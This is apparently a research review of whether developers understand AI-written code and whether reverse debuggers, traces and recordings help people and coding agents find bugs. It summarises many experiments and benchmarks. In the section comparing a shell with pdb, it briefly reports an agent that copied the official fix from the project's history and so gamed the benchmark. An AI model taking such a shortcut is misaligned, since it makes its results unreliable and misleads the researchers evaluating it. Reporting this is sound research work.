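The last of these is hard to escape because the people who most need to check a model's work are the least able to do it, so telling them to be careful won't help much. Other students avoided the debt by having the AI explain things or by rewriting its code until they understood it. The diaries show how the problem develops but not how common it is, and Ahmad had no comparable group of students working without AI.

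Professionals' accounts have similar limits. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and online discussions in which practitioners described losing track of their software. The practitioners reported that maintenance and debugging had become harder and that knowledge was scattered across their teams. But the researchers had searched for phrases such as "loss of understanding," so they found people who were worried about it, and they did not estimate how many developers have the problem. The 20 builders of coding agents described changes too large to read, but nobody tested what they understood.

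Interviews can also mislead when participants know what a study is testing. After the search for planted faults, all 33 participants whose interviews Oertel and colleagues could analyze agreed that they generally understand AI-generated code less well than their own. The researchers had already told them the study's purpose, which may have encouraged that answer. Before they knew it, 18 of the 33 had rated their understanding of their own code and the AI's code equally, 12 had rated their own higher, and three had rated the AI's higher. These earlier ratings seem more trustworthy. They also had some predictive value, since participants needed about 20% less time per fault for each extra point on the five-point scale.

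A survey that Undo commissioned from the research firm Coleman Parkes fits this picture. InfoQ reported in October 2026 that the survey found AI-generated code had increased debugging and failure rates and created a "comprehension gap." This is only weak evidence, because the survey records what people believe about their teams' code, which may differ from what a test of their understanding would show.

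### Did anyone understand their colleagues' code?

Most developers spend their careers working on code that other people wrote. Tavantzis and colleagues acknowledge that developers have always reused libraries and pasted in code they didn't fully understand. In their view, AI has changed how much of this happens and how fast.

The results for unseen code in the Oertel experiment are a rough test of the objection and partly support it. People found 80% of the faults in code they had produced with AI. In code that was new to them, they found 67% and took about twice as long per fault. They evidently learned a good deal about their own code by describing the task, reading the AI's replies and making the result work. A developer who has done this may well know the code better than code written by a colleague.

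On a team, it also matters how well the best-informed developer understands the code, because the others can ask that person for help. Suppose two developers share a program, and one writes a new part by hand. If the experiment's results carry over, the first developer would find about 89% of the faults planted in that part, and the second about 67%. If the first developer used a chatbot instead, the better-informed of the two would find 80%. If a coding agent wrote the part and both developers only skimmed it, both might find close to 67%. Tavantzis and colleagues give no numbers, but they also argue that a gap in one person's knowledge becomes a problem when nobody else on the team can fill it.

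However, unseen code only approximates a colleague's work. Participants had a few minutes with it, whereas colleagues may have discussed the design and reviewed each other's changes for years. A language model had also written two of the three unseen solutions. One participant found the unseen code easier to follow than the code they had generated and said this was because human-written code is usually easier to understand, although an AI had written both.

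### Small programs and short delays

The evidence supports the premise for students and fairly junior developers working on new, small programs. Those who let AI write the code understood it less well soon afterwards. The gap was about 9 percentage points when they searched for faults and 17 on the Trio quiz. In the Balepur experiment, it ranged from almost nothing to 37 points, depending on the question. Those who delegated the most usually had the largest gaps.

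Nobody has measured the gap in a large system written by coding agents. Oertel's participants worked on single functions. The students in Qiao's study worked with less code than the 10,000 or 20,000 lines of weekly changes that one practitioner described. The 247-file shop came closest to a realistic program, but people had written it, and the AI in that experiment was a chatbot. Of the five experiments, only Balepur's tested an agent that edited files, and that agent used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model.

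The gap may be larger in bigger programs. Three of Oertel's participants saw little difference on such small tasks but expected more on larger ones. The planted faults were also all inside one function, where a careful reader can find them without knowing much else, whereas the checkout's double discount involves two functions. But the difference between authors and everyone else could shrink in a large system, where even people who write code by hand know only their own part well.

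Time could also narrow the gap. Participants said they found 59% of the faults in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the code written with AI. Much of the advantage of writing code by hand may therefore be memory, which fades. A developer who had written the shop's checkout by hand might also have forgotten many of the details by the time the accountant noticed the wrong prices. All five experiments tested people on the day they wrote the code, so they did not measure this effect.

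## Do reverse debuggers and traces help people understand programs?

Even if developers understand AI-written code less well than their own, watching it run may not be the best way to help them. Researchers have tested whether reverse debuggers and tracers help by comparing people who used them with people who did the same work without them, nearly always on human-written code.

These experiments are still relevant to AI-written code because most participants had never seen the program before. *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* (2026) criticizes earlier research for relying on programmers who worked in unfamiliar code and had no long-term stake in it. A developer who has just accepted an agent's work is in a similar position, except that they do have a long-term stake in the code.

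### Replay against an ordinary browser debugger

Wang and LaToza asked 20 people to debug Excalidraw, a browser-based whiteboard with 289 code files. Each person had 40 minutes to fix one bug with Replay and 40 minutes to fix another with Chrome's built-in debugger, DevTools. The participants were master's students and junior engineers with at least seven years of programming experience. All of them seemed to be new to Excalidraw and Replay, so they began with a tutorial and a practice task for each tool.

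The researchers put four bugs into the program. Two came from Excalidraw's own list of reported faults, and the researchers invented the others. Five people tried each bug with each tool:

| Bug | Solved with Chrome | Solved with Replay | Median time, Chrome | Median time, Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users cannot clear a frame's name | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40 min | 40 min |
| Attached items line up wrongly | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 11.9 min | 24.2 min |
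| Users cannot add an arrow to the library | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 34.6 min | 40 min |
| Users cannot insert an image | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 40 min | 40 min |

People solved 11 of 20 bugs with Chrome and 9 of 20 with Replay. Neither the success rates nor the times differed significantly. The 12-minute gap in median times on the second bug means little, because the median of five people is just one person's time. With so few participants, Replay users would have had to solve about 18 of the 20 bugs to do significantly better than Chrome users. The experiment is good evidence that Replay did not greatly improve debugging, but it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

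Replay did reduce how often people ran the program, from a median of 10 times per session with Chrome to 2 (*p* < 0.001). With Chrome, they often ran it just to look up a value or check whether it reached a certain line. They still visited about as many files and functions and looked up about as many values with Replay.

### Where Replay users got stuck

Replay lists the user's clicks and keystrokes and can jump from one to the code that handles it. Two-thirds of Replay users started this way, but fewer than a third of those got from the click to the function they needed. A click comes before the fault, so they had to work forwards from it and decide which function calls to look inside, much as they would in an ordinary debugger.

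Stepping backwards is useful when you start from a point after the fault, such as a wrong result on the screen. Replay could jump from a printed message to the line that printed it, but these bugs didn't print any messages, and Replay had no similar feature for graphics.

The arrow bug shows a more basic problem. One function corrupted a value, and another failed later when it used that value. Participants could step backwards from the failure, but Replay didn't help them find the code that had changed the value. Running a watchpoint backwards finds that code, and rr can do this, so Wang and LaToza's result is better evidence about Replay than about rr.

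Some difficulties were simpler. Three people pressed the button that plays the recording when they needed the one that stops at breakpoints. Four tried to print a variable on the line that defined it, but Replay inserted the print statement above that line, where the variable did not exist yet. Replay also failed to record the click that inserted an image, because that click happened in the operating system's file window.

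Midway through the study, Replay's interface changed unexpectedly and lost breakpoints, along with the buttons for running backwards or forwards to them. Some participants therefore had fewer ways to move through a recording than others. Experienced users would probably make fewer mistakes with the buttons, but Wang and LaToza argue that these users would still run into the limits of Replay's design.

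Starting by using the error message to find the relevant code made more difference than either tool. Two of the bugs produced an error message, and 8 of the 20 people who worked on them started this way. They reached the key function in a median of 1.8 minutes, compared with 14 minutes for the others (*p* = 0.003). The 8 chose this approach themselves, so they may also have been better at debugging.

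### Faults that are easy to repeat

Timelapse, an earlier recorder for web pages, had similarly disappointing results. For *Interactive Record/Replay for Web Application Debugging*, Burg, Bailey and colleagues (2013) recruited 14 web developers and used two to refine the experiment. The other 12 worked on a Space Invaders game and a color picker, each with about 500 or 600 lines of code, not counting libraries. They had up to 45 minutes per task and could use Timelapse for one of the two, after half an hour of training.

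Timelapse made no significant difference to participants' speed, success, or share of time spent reproducing faults. They reproduced faults a median of 22 times, but this typically took only 10–15% of their time, or about 5 to 7 minutes of a full session, so even instant replay could not have saved much more than that. People with Timelapse also seemed more willing to repeat a fault because it was so easy.

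In both experiments, people could trigger the faults whenever they liked, so neither measured how much a recording helps with intermittent faults, where it should help most. But a developer who just wants to learn what new code does can usually run it at will, so the comparison seems fair for that purpose.

The most successful participants worked methodically and used Timelapse to speed up what they already did. One moved back and forth through a function, comparing the program's state before and after each call, until they found the faulty one. Less skilled developers followed guesses they hadn't checked, and the tool distracted them. This is an observation about 12 people, but it is a bad sign for the proposal, because the developers who most need help with AI-written code may be the least able to use a recording.

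### Asking why something is on the screen

The Java Whyline, which lets a developer click on something on the screen and ask why it is there, did much better. In *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (2009), Ko and Myers gave it to 10 master's students and gave another 10 an ordinary breakpoint debugger. Both tools had the same interface, so only the debugging features differed. Students had 30 minutes for each of two real bug reports about ArgoUML, a 150,000-line program for designing Java software, to find the cause and recommend a change. They could not edit the code.

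The first report was a request to remove a checkbox that did nothing. All 10 Whyline users succeeded, compared with 3 of the others, and they were about twice as fast. Most Whyline users needed to ask only one or two questions. The other group mainly searched the code for text. ArgoUML stored the checkbox's label in a compressed file with its translations, so searching for the label didn't lead them to the right place. The task suited the Whyline unusually well, though many real programs also store their text separately from their code.

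In the second task, a list left out a class because another class had the same name. Four Whyline users succeeded, and nobody in the other group did. Ko and Myers report this difference as significant, but an exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives a *p* of about 0.09. Even people who found the faulty code took a long time to see what was wrong with it. Ko and Myers explain that the Whyline shows what caused a result but not what the program was supposed to do.

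*Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program Output* reports that an earlier Whyline, for a very simple language called Alice, cut debugging time by a factor of 8. The benefit was smaller in a realistic program, but still large for a debugging tool.

### Questions about programs with no known bug

In *Time-Traveling Debugging Queries* (2021), Willembrinck, Costiou and colleagues came closer to testing comprehension, because none of their programs had a bug to find. They built 12 queries into a debugger for the programming language Pharo. A query runs the program step by step and lists, for example, every call to a function or every change to a variable. The programmer can then jump from any result to the moment it happened in the run.

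The researchers asked 34 people to complete five tasks with the ordinary debugger and five similar ones with both the debugger and the queries. They left out two people who never used the queries. A typical task was to say how many times a program called a certain function and from where. For the shop's faulty order, a query about the discount function would return two calls, both from line 6.

Half the participants started with the ordinary tools and half with the queries, which turned out to matter:

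| | Ordinary tools first | Queries first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with ordinary tools | 2.13 of 5 | 2.63 of 5 |
| Correct answers with queries | 3.50 of 5 | 4.25 of 5 |
| Time with ordinary tools | 59.9 min | 32.9 min |
| Time with queries | 30.5 min | 36.3 min |

The queries raised the average score from about 2.4 to 3.9. Willembrinck and colleagues call this a 39% improvement, but 3.9 is about 63% higher than the score with the ordinary tools. Accuracy rose in both groups, so this gain seems fairly reliable.

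The overall time saving of 28% is less convincing because it came entirely from people who had practiced such tasks before using the queries. People who started with the queries took slightly longer with them than they later did without them.

The tasks also favored the queries, because the researchers had designed both around the same six types of question. They used the queries to draw up the first list of correct answers, but then checked those answers by hand and accepted other reasonable ones. The experiment gives strong evidence that a query is a better way to count calls than stepping through a program by hand, but weaker evidence that people understood the programs better afterwards, since the researchers never tested them without the tool.

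### Suggesting what to look for

A query helps only someone who already has a question. *Hypothesis-Based Debuggers* (Alaboudi, 2023) presents Hypothesizer, a tool designed to remove that requirement. It searches a trace for patterns that fit possible explanations of a fault, ranks the explanations, and gives the developer steps for checking each one. Developers fixed significantly more faults with Hypothesizer than with ordinary debuggers and the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow. Wang and LaToza report that it also saved time.

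In a separate randomized experiment, Alaboudi compared two other kinds of help. People with a tool that helped them identify the right explanation were six times as successful at fixing faults as people with a tool that pointed to the faulty code. LaToza, who supervised this research, concludes that developers often need to know why a line is wrong as well as where it is. In the checkout, a tool could highlight the discount call on line 6, but that call looks reasonable, so an explanation such as "a retry applies the discount again" would be much more useful.

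### Is it the answers that help?

Wang and LaToza suspect that such tools help when they do some of the investigating, but not when they leave people to examine the trace themselves. The results for Replay, Timelapse, the Whyline and Hypothesizer fit this explanation.

Wang and LaToza describe a study with 24 participants in which users of Traceglasses, a debugger for browsing traces, took about as long as people using a breakpoint debugger. An add-on called Omission Finder looked for code that should have run but did not. It saved time only when the fault was such an omission and the trace was long.

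NuzzleBug lets students ask "why" and "why not" questions about programs in Scratch, a language for beginners. Students using it were significantly more successful on only one of eight tasks, which suggests that getting answers to such questions isn't enough. It helped most with bugs in complex programs. In a short program, a student can probably find the cause just by reading, so an answer from the tool saves little work.

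The results may depend as much on how well the task suited the tool as on the tool's design. Ko and Myers chose bugs that people could see on the screen and click on, and Willembrinck and colleagues asked questions that their queries could answer. But Wang and LaToza's bugs produced no printed messages that developers could use to jump to the code in Replay. In most cases, the researchers who built the tool also tested it, and they may have chosen tasks that suited it. Even so, Timelapse's creators, including Ko, who had also built the Whyline, found no benefit.

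This is consistent with LaToza's broader theory that developers' questions depend on the task, and that a tool makes them more productive if it supports the questions they ask. The theory is plausible, but it predicts little unless someone knows in advance what developers will ask. The participants in these experiments all had a known bug to investigate or a question to answer, but someone who has just merged an agent's change may have neither. Chiplunkar and Pit-Claudel intend their tracer for that situation too, but have not yet tested it with users.

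### Live values beside AI-written code

*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used AI-written code to test Projection Boxes, which show live values in small panels beside the code. The 17 participants, 15 of them students, had ten minutes for each of two tasks. In each task, they all had to choose from the same five AI suggestions and fix the code if necessary. Eight saw live values, while the other nine had a run button and could add print statements.

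One task was to find the most common pair of neighboring letters in a text and, if there was a tie, return the pair that comes first in the alphabet. All five suggestions were wrong. For the text "tctcagag," a program with this fault might produce the following values:

```
counts = {"tc": 2, "ct": 1, "ca": 1, "ag": 2, "ga": 1}
result = "tc"
```

Someone who sees only the result might easily accept it, because "tc" appears twice. The counts show that "ag" also appears twice, so it should have been the answer.

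The other task was to calculate statistics from a table of dog data with the pandas library. Two of the five suggestions were correct. Ferdowsi and colleagues counted a validation as successful if the person submitted a correct solution or correctly identified the bugs in their chosen suggestion before time ran out.

| | Live values | Run button | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed validations, letter pairs | 0 of 8 | 3 of 9 | .206 |
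| Failed validations, table of dogs | 0 of 8 | 3 of 9 | .206 |
| Share of time with the suggestions open, letter pairs | 25% | 37% | .14 |
| Share of time with the suggestions open, table of dogs | 14% | 30% | .02 |

All six failures were in the group without live values. Three people accepted a solution that handled ties wrongly. One of them never ran the code, and the other two tried only one suggestion. One of those two relied partly on a comment in the AI's code that wrongly described the order as alphabetical.

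In the task with the table of dogs, three people ran out of time before they could judge the suggestions. One kept changing print statements and rerunning the code, then said, "I forgot which ones looked decent."

The difference was not significant in either task. One person failed both, so the six failures came from five of the nine people in that group. Comparing the number of people who failed at least once would give a *p* of about 0.03 with the same statistical test. But the researchers did not plan that comparison, and trying several ways of counting after seeing the results makes a low *p* more likely by chance. The result is promising, but the experiment should be repeated with more participants before anyone relies on it.

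The live values seem to have helped as the researchers hoped. Five of the eight people who had them noticed the tie by looking at intermediate values, compared with one in the other group. However, the example text happened to contain a tie. Without one, every value would have looked right.

On the table task, people with live values also reported significantly less mental demand, effort and frustration, and were more satisfied with their performance. The letter-pair task showed no such benefit. Everyone with live values discovered that the code needed fixing, but the display did not help much if they had no idea how to fix it. Neither task showed a significant difference in completion time or in people's confidence in their solutions.

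The drop in reading time could add to comprehension debt. One participant said of the table task, "I didn't look too closely in the actual code," and relied on the values instead. That is sensible for a script used once, which is how participants saw this task. But someone who has to maintain the code might judge its correctness more accurately and still know little about how it works. Ferdowsi and colleagues measured whether people judged the code correctly, but not how well they understood it afterwards. They also cite earlier studies of live displays for human-written code. Some found that people fixed bugs faster, while others found no improvement in learning or in how efficiently people understood code.

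The suggestions came from 2023-era models, and a current model would probably get both tasks right. Faults in today's AI-written code are more likely to involve several parts of a large program. Live displays work less well on such faults, which is partly why Ferdowsi and colleagues chose small, self-contained tasks.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

None of these experiments tested a reverse debugger on AI-written code. A good one would start with developers who ask a coding agent to add a feature to a program of realistic size and accept the result as they normally would. Researchers would then randomly assign them to spend half an hour in one of three ways:

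- reading the code, with an ordinary debugger available
- exploring recordings of it with a reverse debugger and a searchable trace
- asking an agent to explain it.

The second group would need several days of practice beforehand, so that the experiment did not mainly measure how quickly people learn a new tool.

Everyone would then put the tools away and predict what the program does in new situations. For the checkout, one question might be how much a customer pays if the first request times out. The questions should cover both recorded and unrecorded behavior. A month later, the same people would change the code and find planted faults, including some that occur occasionally.

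If the people with recordings did better only on behavior they had watched, the tools would be useful for diagnosing faults but a poor substitute for reading the code. If they also did better on new situations and made safer changes, that would strongly support having developers watch AI-written code run. If an agent's explanation worked just as well, few developers would have reason to learn a reverse debugger.

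The experiment would need many more participants than any of the earlier ones. If half the readers and 70% of the people with recordings answered a question correctly, researchers would need about 93 people in each group, or roughly 280 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Asking each person several questions would reduce that number, but probably not to 34, the number of participants in the largest of these studies.

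## Do coding agents find more bugs when they can inspect a running program?

Some debuggers did little to help people, who had to learn the tool and then decide where to look. A coding agent can read a tool's instructions in seconds and doesn't get tired of a long search. Undo and Replay expect agents to fix more bugs with an execution recording than without one, and expect that advantage to last as models improve. Several research groups have tested agents with and without debuggers, nearly always on known bugs.

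Most coding agents can inspect a running program without a debugger. They can usually run commands in a shell, so they can add a print statement to the code, run the program and read the output. Studies therefore need to test whether a debugger or an execution recording gives agents something they can't get as easily this way.

### How an agent uses a debugger

A language model only reads and writes text, so another program has to operate the debugger for it. Under MCP, that program sends the model a list of functions, each with a name, a description and the inputs it requires. The model outputs the name of a function and its input values. The program runs the corresponding debugger commands and returns the result as text, and the model then chooses its next step.

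*DebugHarness* (Sun, Yang et al., 2026) connects a model in this way to rr, to GDB (the standard debugger on Linux) and to a tool that displays the heap, the memory a program requests while it runs. It also checks each command before running it, because models sometimes invent commands that don't exist.

Every debugger step needs a new reply from the model, which takes time and costs money, so commands that suit a person can be wasteful for an agent. In *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis*, Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent pdb, Python's ordinary debugger. On the 191 tasks where the agent tried pdb, it used the command for moving to the next line about ten times per task and abandoned the attempt in 53% of tasks.

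Their own interface answers each request with everything that happened during one function call. For the second discount in the faulty order, the answer would look roughly like this:

```
Function    apply_discount, call 2
Called by   checkout, call 1
Argument    order = {"total": 90}
Line 2      order["total"]: 90 -> 81
Returns     None
```

One answer contains the starting value, the change and the caller. With pdb, an agent would need several commands to collect them. The agent moves through the run with a small set of commands:

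| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| break | Marks all calls to a function, or only those that meet a condition |
| continue, prev | Moves to the next or the previous marked call |
| step-into, step-out | Moves to a function that the current one called, or to its caller |
| call-tree | Lists the calls that followed from this one, with their arguments and results |
| execute | Runs an extra statement, such as a print, at a chosen moment |

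Designers like commands that go backwards because an agent usually starts with a symptom, and the cause came earlier. Sun and colleagues add that an ordinary debugger can't undo a step, so one careless command may force the agent to start again. Their example is a crash in mruby, a Ruby interpreter. One function removed a piece of code without clearing a saved reference to it, and the program crashed later when it followed that reference. The function had finished by then, so the crash report didn't mention it. An earlier repair agent that could only read the code had failed on this bug. Their agent used watchpoints to trace the outdated reference back to a different file, where the line to clear it was missing. Undo went further and left out breakpoints and forward stepping.

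Answers also have to be short, because a model can take in only so much text at once and a raw memory dump can use up all of that space. Xiang and colleagues show only the first and last iterations of a long loop, limit the list of calls to three levels, and trace individual lines only in the call that the agent is viewing. Sun and colleagues let the model write a short script that processes the debugger's output and returns, for example, the number of damaged memory blocks. Like folding a trace, shortening the output risks hiding an error that occurs only in the middle of a long loop, so the agent may never ask about it.

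The interface that Xiang and colleagues built has a backward command, but it reruns the program when it needs more detail, about five times per task, rather than replaying a recording. It therefore works best if the fault appears every time. To investigate the wrong price, an agent would first have to suspect the timeout, then write a stand-in for the payment service that reliably times out.

### Older models needed help with debuggers

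Yuan, Moss and colleagues (2025) ran one of the earlier large tests in *debug-gym*. They used SWE-bench Lite, a set of about 300 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent succeeds if its change passes the project's tests. Every agent could read files, rewrite code and run the tests. Some could also use the Python debugger, pdb, either from the start or only after five attempts at a repair.

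| Model | No pdb | pdb from the start | pdb after five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| o1-preview | 10.7% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 48.4% | 52.1% |

GPT-4o did slightly worse when it had pdb from the start, while the two reasoning models did much better. But none of these agents had a shell, so without pdb they could print a value only by rewriting the code, and the rules allowed ten rewrites per task. The large gains therefore partly reflect how few other ways the agents had to inspect a running program.

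In *InspectCoder*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the model Qwen2.5-Max repair 607 faulty programs it had written. Software between the model and the Python debugger pdb tracked the debugger's state, rejected commands that were invalid at that point and trimmed the output. With this software, the model repaired 67.9% of the programs. With direct access to pdb, it repaired only 25.7%, because invalid commands corrupted the debugging session and long outputs confused the model. When it had no debugger and had to predict what one would show, it repaired 58.9%.

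Direct access seems to have been much worse than no debugger, and the managed debugger scored 9 percentage points higher than the imagined one. The exact size of the drop from direct access is doubtful, because the paper's results table implies that the extra layer added 42 points, but its text gives an improvement of only 5.44%.

Other researchers have tried delegating the debugging or training models to do it. *Pdb or Not to Be* (Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee, 2026) describes Debug2Fix, a system by Spandan Garg and Yufan Huang that hands debugging to a second, specialized agent. This improved repairs, but giving the same debugger functions directly to the main agent did not. The main agent rarely used them, and success on Java programs stayed flat for two models and fell for a third. In work on another system, SWE-PDB, models with pdb seldom inspected values until they were trained to do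 so, after which they also repaired more bugs.

Delegation didn't help when Magnuson and colleagues tried it themselves. Their two models solved 52.4% and 53.8% of the tasks with delegation, compared with 55.6% and 58.4% as plain agents with a shell. The researchers ran each version only once, however, and gaps of a few points can reverse on a second run.

### Faults that newer models find by reading

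Newer models are much better at predicting what a program will do without running it, so they have less need to inspect its values as it runs. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) recount in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* that earlier models correctly predicted 46–81% of the outputs of very short Python functions, while recent ones predict 93–98%.

They tested this on 144 solutions to LeetCode programming puzzles, most under 25 lines long. They planted 610 faults, one per copy of a program. Each was a small edit to a single line, such as a number off by one or a reversed comparison. Each agent received the puzzle description and the faulty code, but no tests, and had to name the faulty line.

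Models may have seen these puzzles and their solutions in training. To make the code less familiar, Daxerer and colleagues also rewrote every program in up to five ways that didn't change its behavior, such as renaming variables or adding code that did nothing. They kept the descriptions the same, so a model could still recognize the puzzle.

Two of the models, Sol 6.1 and Luna 6, come from OpenAI, and the third, Qwen 3.8, is one that anyone can download. From the source code alone, they located between 98.2% and 99.9% of the faults in the original programs. The rewritten programs were slightly harder:

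| Model | Source code only | Tools optional | Told to use tools | Increase in text processed when told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 6 | 96.7% | 98.2% | 98.8% | 27.0 times |
| Qwen 3.8 | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 14.7 times |
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 18.4 times |

The tools removed 63% of Luna 6's errors and 61% of Qwen 3.8's, but both models made so few errors without them that accuracy rose by only 2.1 and 1.3 percentage points. The cost in dollars rose by a factor of 3.4 to 5.0, less than the amount of text did, because providers charge less for text that a model has already processed. Sol 6.1 without tools was more accurate and faster than either of the other models with them, so for programs like these, switching to a better model helps more than adding a debugger.

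Many of the remaining errors came from double negatives in some of the rewritten programs, such as "if not not paid" in place of "if paid," which look wrong but work correctly. In the two hardest kinds of rewriting, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 blamed one of these conditions in about 70% of the mistakes they made only on the rewritten code. Running the program shows that the condition is harmless.

The tools included a debugger and a simpler function that ran a script on inputs the agent chose and returned the output. When the tools were optional, the agents used the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs, and Qwen 3.8 still gained as much as when it was told to use the tools. Most of the benefit probably came from running the program, but the experiment didn't test scripts alone, so it can't separate their effect from the debugger's.

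In an earlier experiment on disguised LeetCode puzzles, which Daxerer and colleagues also cite, optional tools raised Qwen 3.6's repair rate from 78.0% to 94.8% but GPT-5.4's only from 91.3% to 91.7%. We would expect this pattern if limited ability was a large part of the problem, and it is evidence against the claim that agents mainly lack information about the program's execution.

However, the tasks were unusually well suited to finding bugs by reading the code. The code fit on one screen, and the agent was given an exact description of what it should do and told that it contained one fault. The shop's developer had no such description of the checkout and hadn't been told how many faults it contained.

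### A shell or a debugger

Magnuson and colleagues used real software instead. Their 500 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of issues from Python projects that people had checked for quality. They built two agents that were the same except for how they could observe the program. One had a shell, while the other had pdb and a restricted way to run Python. They later added a third with both. Each agent attempted every task three times with each of two downloadable models:

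| Model | Shell | pdb | Shell and pdb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra (Nvidia) | 56.7% | 49.6% | 58.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 56.7% | 40.3% | 57.9% |

Both models did worse when pdb replaced the shell, and improved by a little over one percentage point when pdb was added to it, which is about as much as results might vary between runs. So the loss in the middle column comes from removing the shell, and pdb made little difference to agents that kept the shell.

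Two agents with similar scores might still be good at different problems. In any single pair of runs, the pdb agent did solve some that the shell agent missed. But so would a second run of the shell agent, because models don't solve the same problems every time. To allow for this, Magnuson and colleagues considered every pairing of a shell run with a pdb run. If the shell agent solved a problem in *a* of its three runs and the pdb agent in *b* of its three, the share of the nine pairings with at least one success is

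1 − (3 − *a*)(3 − *b*) / 9

With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, for example, this gives 1 − 2/9, or about 78%. Averaged over all 500 problems, one run of each agent together solved 60.3% with Nemotron and 60.0% with GPT-OSS. Running the shell agent twice instead did better, solving 62.7% and 64.7% respectively.

The same reasoning weakens some earlier claims. For example, Wang and colleagues report that InspectCoder fixed 33 programs that four other methods couldn't, but Magnuson and colleagues point out that this figure comes from a single run of each method.

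Several details of the comparison probably favored the shell. Models have likely had far more practice with shells than with debuggers, and Nvidia lists SWE-bench Verified among its sources of training material for Nemotron. The pdb agent also had to use the debugger successfully before it could edit anything. The researchers added this rule because the agent kept changing code without looking at the program's state. In an early run, though, an agent used the shell to find the official fix in the project's history and applied it, so the researchers removed that history.

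### Results in favor of traces and recordings

Xiang and colleagues tested their function-by-function interface on the same 500 issues and found a much larger gain. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an agent with only a shell solved 55.0% of the issues. Adding pdb raised this to 55.8%, which fits the small effect that Magnuson and colleagues found. With the new interface instead of pdb, the agent solved 63.8%. It solved 62 issues that the shell-only agent had missed and failed on 18 that the shell-only agent had solved. The agent with the new interface cost an average of $1.28 per task, compared with $1.62 for the pdb agent and $1.02 for the shell-only agent.

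On the smaller SWE-bench Lite, the researchers added the parts of the interface's output one at a time. Without any of them, the agent solved 130 of 300 issues. It solved 142 when it could see which lines ran and what they changed, 145 when it also saw the arguments of each call, and 152 when it saw the returned values as well. Weaker models used the interface less often and gained less from it. Qwen3 improved by only 2.2 percentage points on the larger set.

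The opposite happened with the LeetCode puzzles, where the weaker models had the most to gain. The best model made almost no errors on the puzzles, while real projects still leave plenty, and an agent has to be fairly capable to investigate them usefully. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and nobody has shown that today's models have the same advantage.

Only Sun and colleagues tested a true reverse debugger without also selling one. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 try to repair 200 security flaws in C and C++ programs, each with an input that reliably triggered it. A repair counted as successful if the input no longer caused a failure and the program passed its tests.

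| Version of the agent | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|
| No debugger | 154 (77.0%) |
| GDB only | 164 (82.0%) |
| GDB, rr and the heap tool | 179 (89.5%) |

A gap like the one between the first two versions would arise by chance about one time in five, so GDB alone may have made no difference. The improvement from GDB alone to the full set of tools is statistically significant (*p* < 0.05). The researchers removed rr and the heap tool together, so the experiment can't show how much of that improvement came from running the program backwards.

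Without the advanced tools, the repair rate for use-after-free flaws, in which a program uses memory it has already freed, fell from 86.7% to 70.6%. A reverse debugger should help most with these flaws because their cause can come long before the crash. The repair rate barely fell for stack overflows, whose cause is usually close to the symptom. But the agent without a debugger repaired five flaws that the agent with one did not, mostly because the compiler had rearranged the program so heavily that the debugger's information was misleading.

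Complete traces also help automatic tools that aren't coding agents, such as Tregression, which compares a trace of a working version of a program with one of a broken version and follows the differences back to the cause. When Pei and colleagues used a language model to fill in steps missing from the traces, Tregression's success rate on a collection of real Java faults rose from 73% to 89%. This result is sometimes mistakenly taken as evidence about AI agents.

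The companies' own evidence is even more favorable. In Replay's test of 177 problems, Claude Code solved 61% by itself and 76% with recordings, a difference of about 27 problems that is unlikely to be luck. But Replay sells the recordings, chose the problems and ran the test, so someone else should repeat it. Undo's trials concern a single crash in GDB, so they can show how an agent uses a recording but not how often recordings help.

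### Why the results differ

Task difficulty explains only part of the disagreement. The LeetCode programs were so easy that a debugger could add little, but the agents in the Magnuson experiment failed more than 40% of their tasks, and pdb barely helped them either.

The form in which a debugger returns information seems to matter more. Xiang and colleagues used the same SWE-bench Verified issues as Magnuson and also found that pdb added almost nothing, but they got a clear gain from an interface that showed whole function calls and could move backwards. Daxerer and Magnuson gave their agents only an ordinary debugger, so their results are good evidence against adding pdb to a coding agent but little evidence either way about recordings. Xiang's agents may also have had more to gain from a good trace, because they had to reproduce each fault from its description, while Magnuson's could run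 the tests that the repair had to pass.

The programming language also matters. In C and C++, a faulty line can damage a value that belongs to an unrelated part of the program. The code around the crash gives a model little indication that it should check that line, but a watchpoint on the damaged value identifies it. Python prevents most faults of this kind.

Recordings should help most with faults that are hard to reproduce, but these experiments barely tested such faults. A benchmark needs faults that appear reliably, because otherwise nobody can check whether an agent has fixed them. An agent can investigate a reliable fault by adding print statements and rerunning the program as often as it needs to. The shop's agent couldn't do that with a timeout that happened once, three weeks ago, on a customer's order.

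Large changes were also rare, with only 22 of the 500 official fixes in SWE-bench Verified touching three or more files. With so few examples, Magnuson and colleagues found no sign that the shell's lead over pdb changed as the fixes got larger. None of the independent comparisons ran the strongest current models on programs of realistic size, so the claim that recordings will keep their advantage as models improve is still untested under those conditions.

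In all of these experiments, the agent started with a bug report, a failing test, a crash or at least the knowledge that a fault existed. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) instead asks agents to find and fix problems in real web applications before any user reports them. The best of 15 leading agents passed 59.0% of the 200 tasks, and nine passed fewer than half. When the researchers supplied a detailed description of the bug, the five agents they tested this way each passed about 96%.

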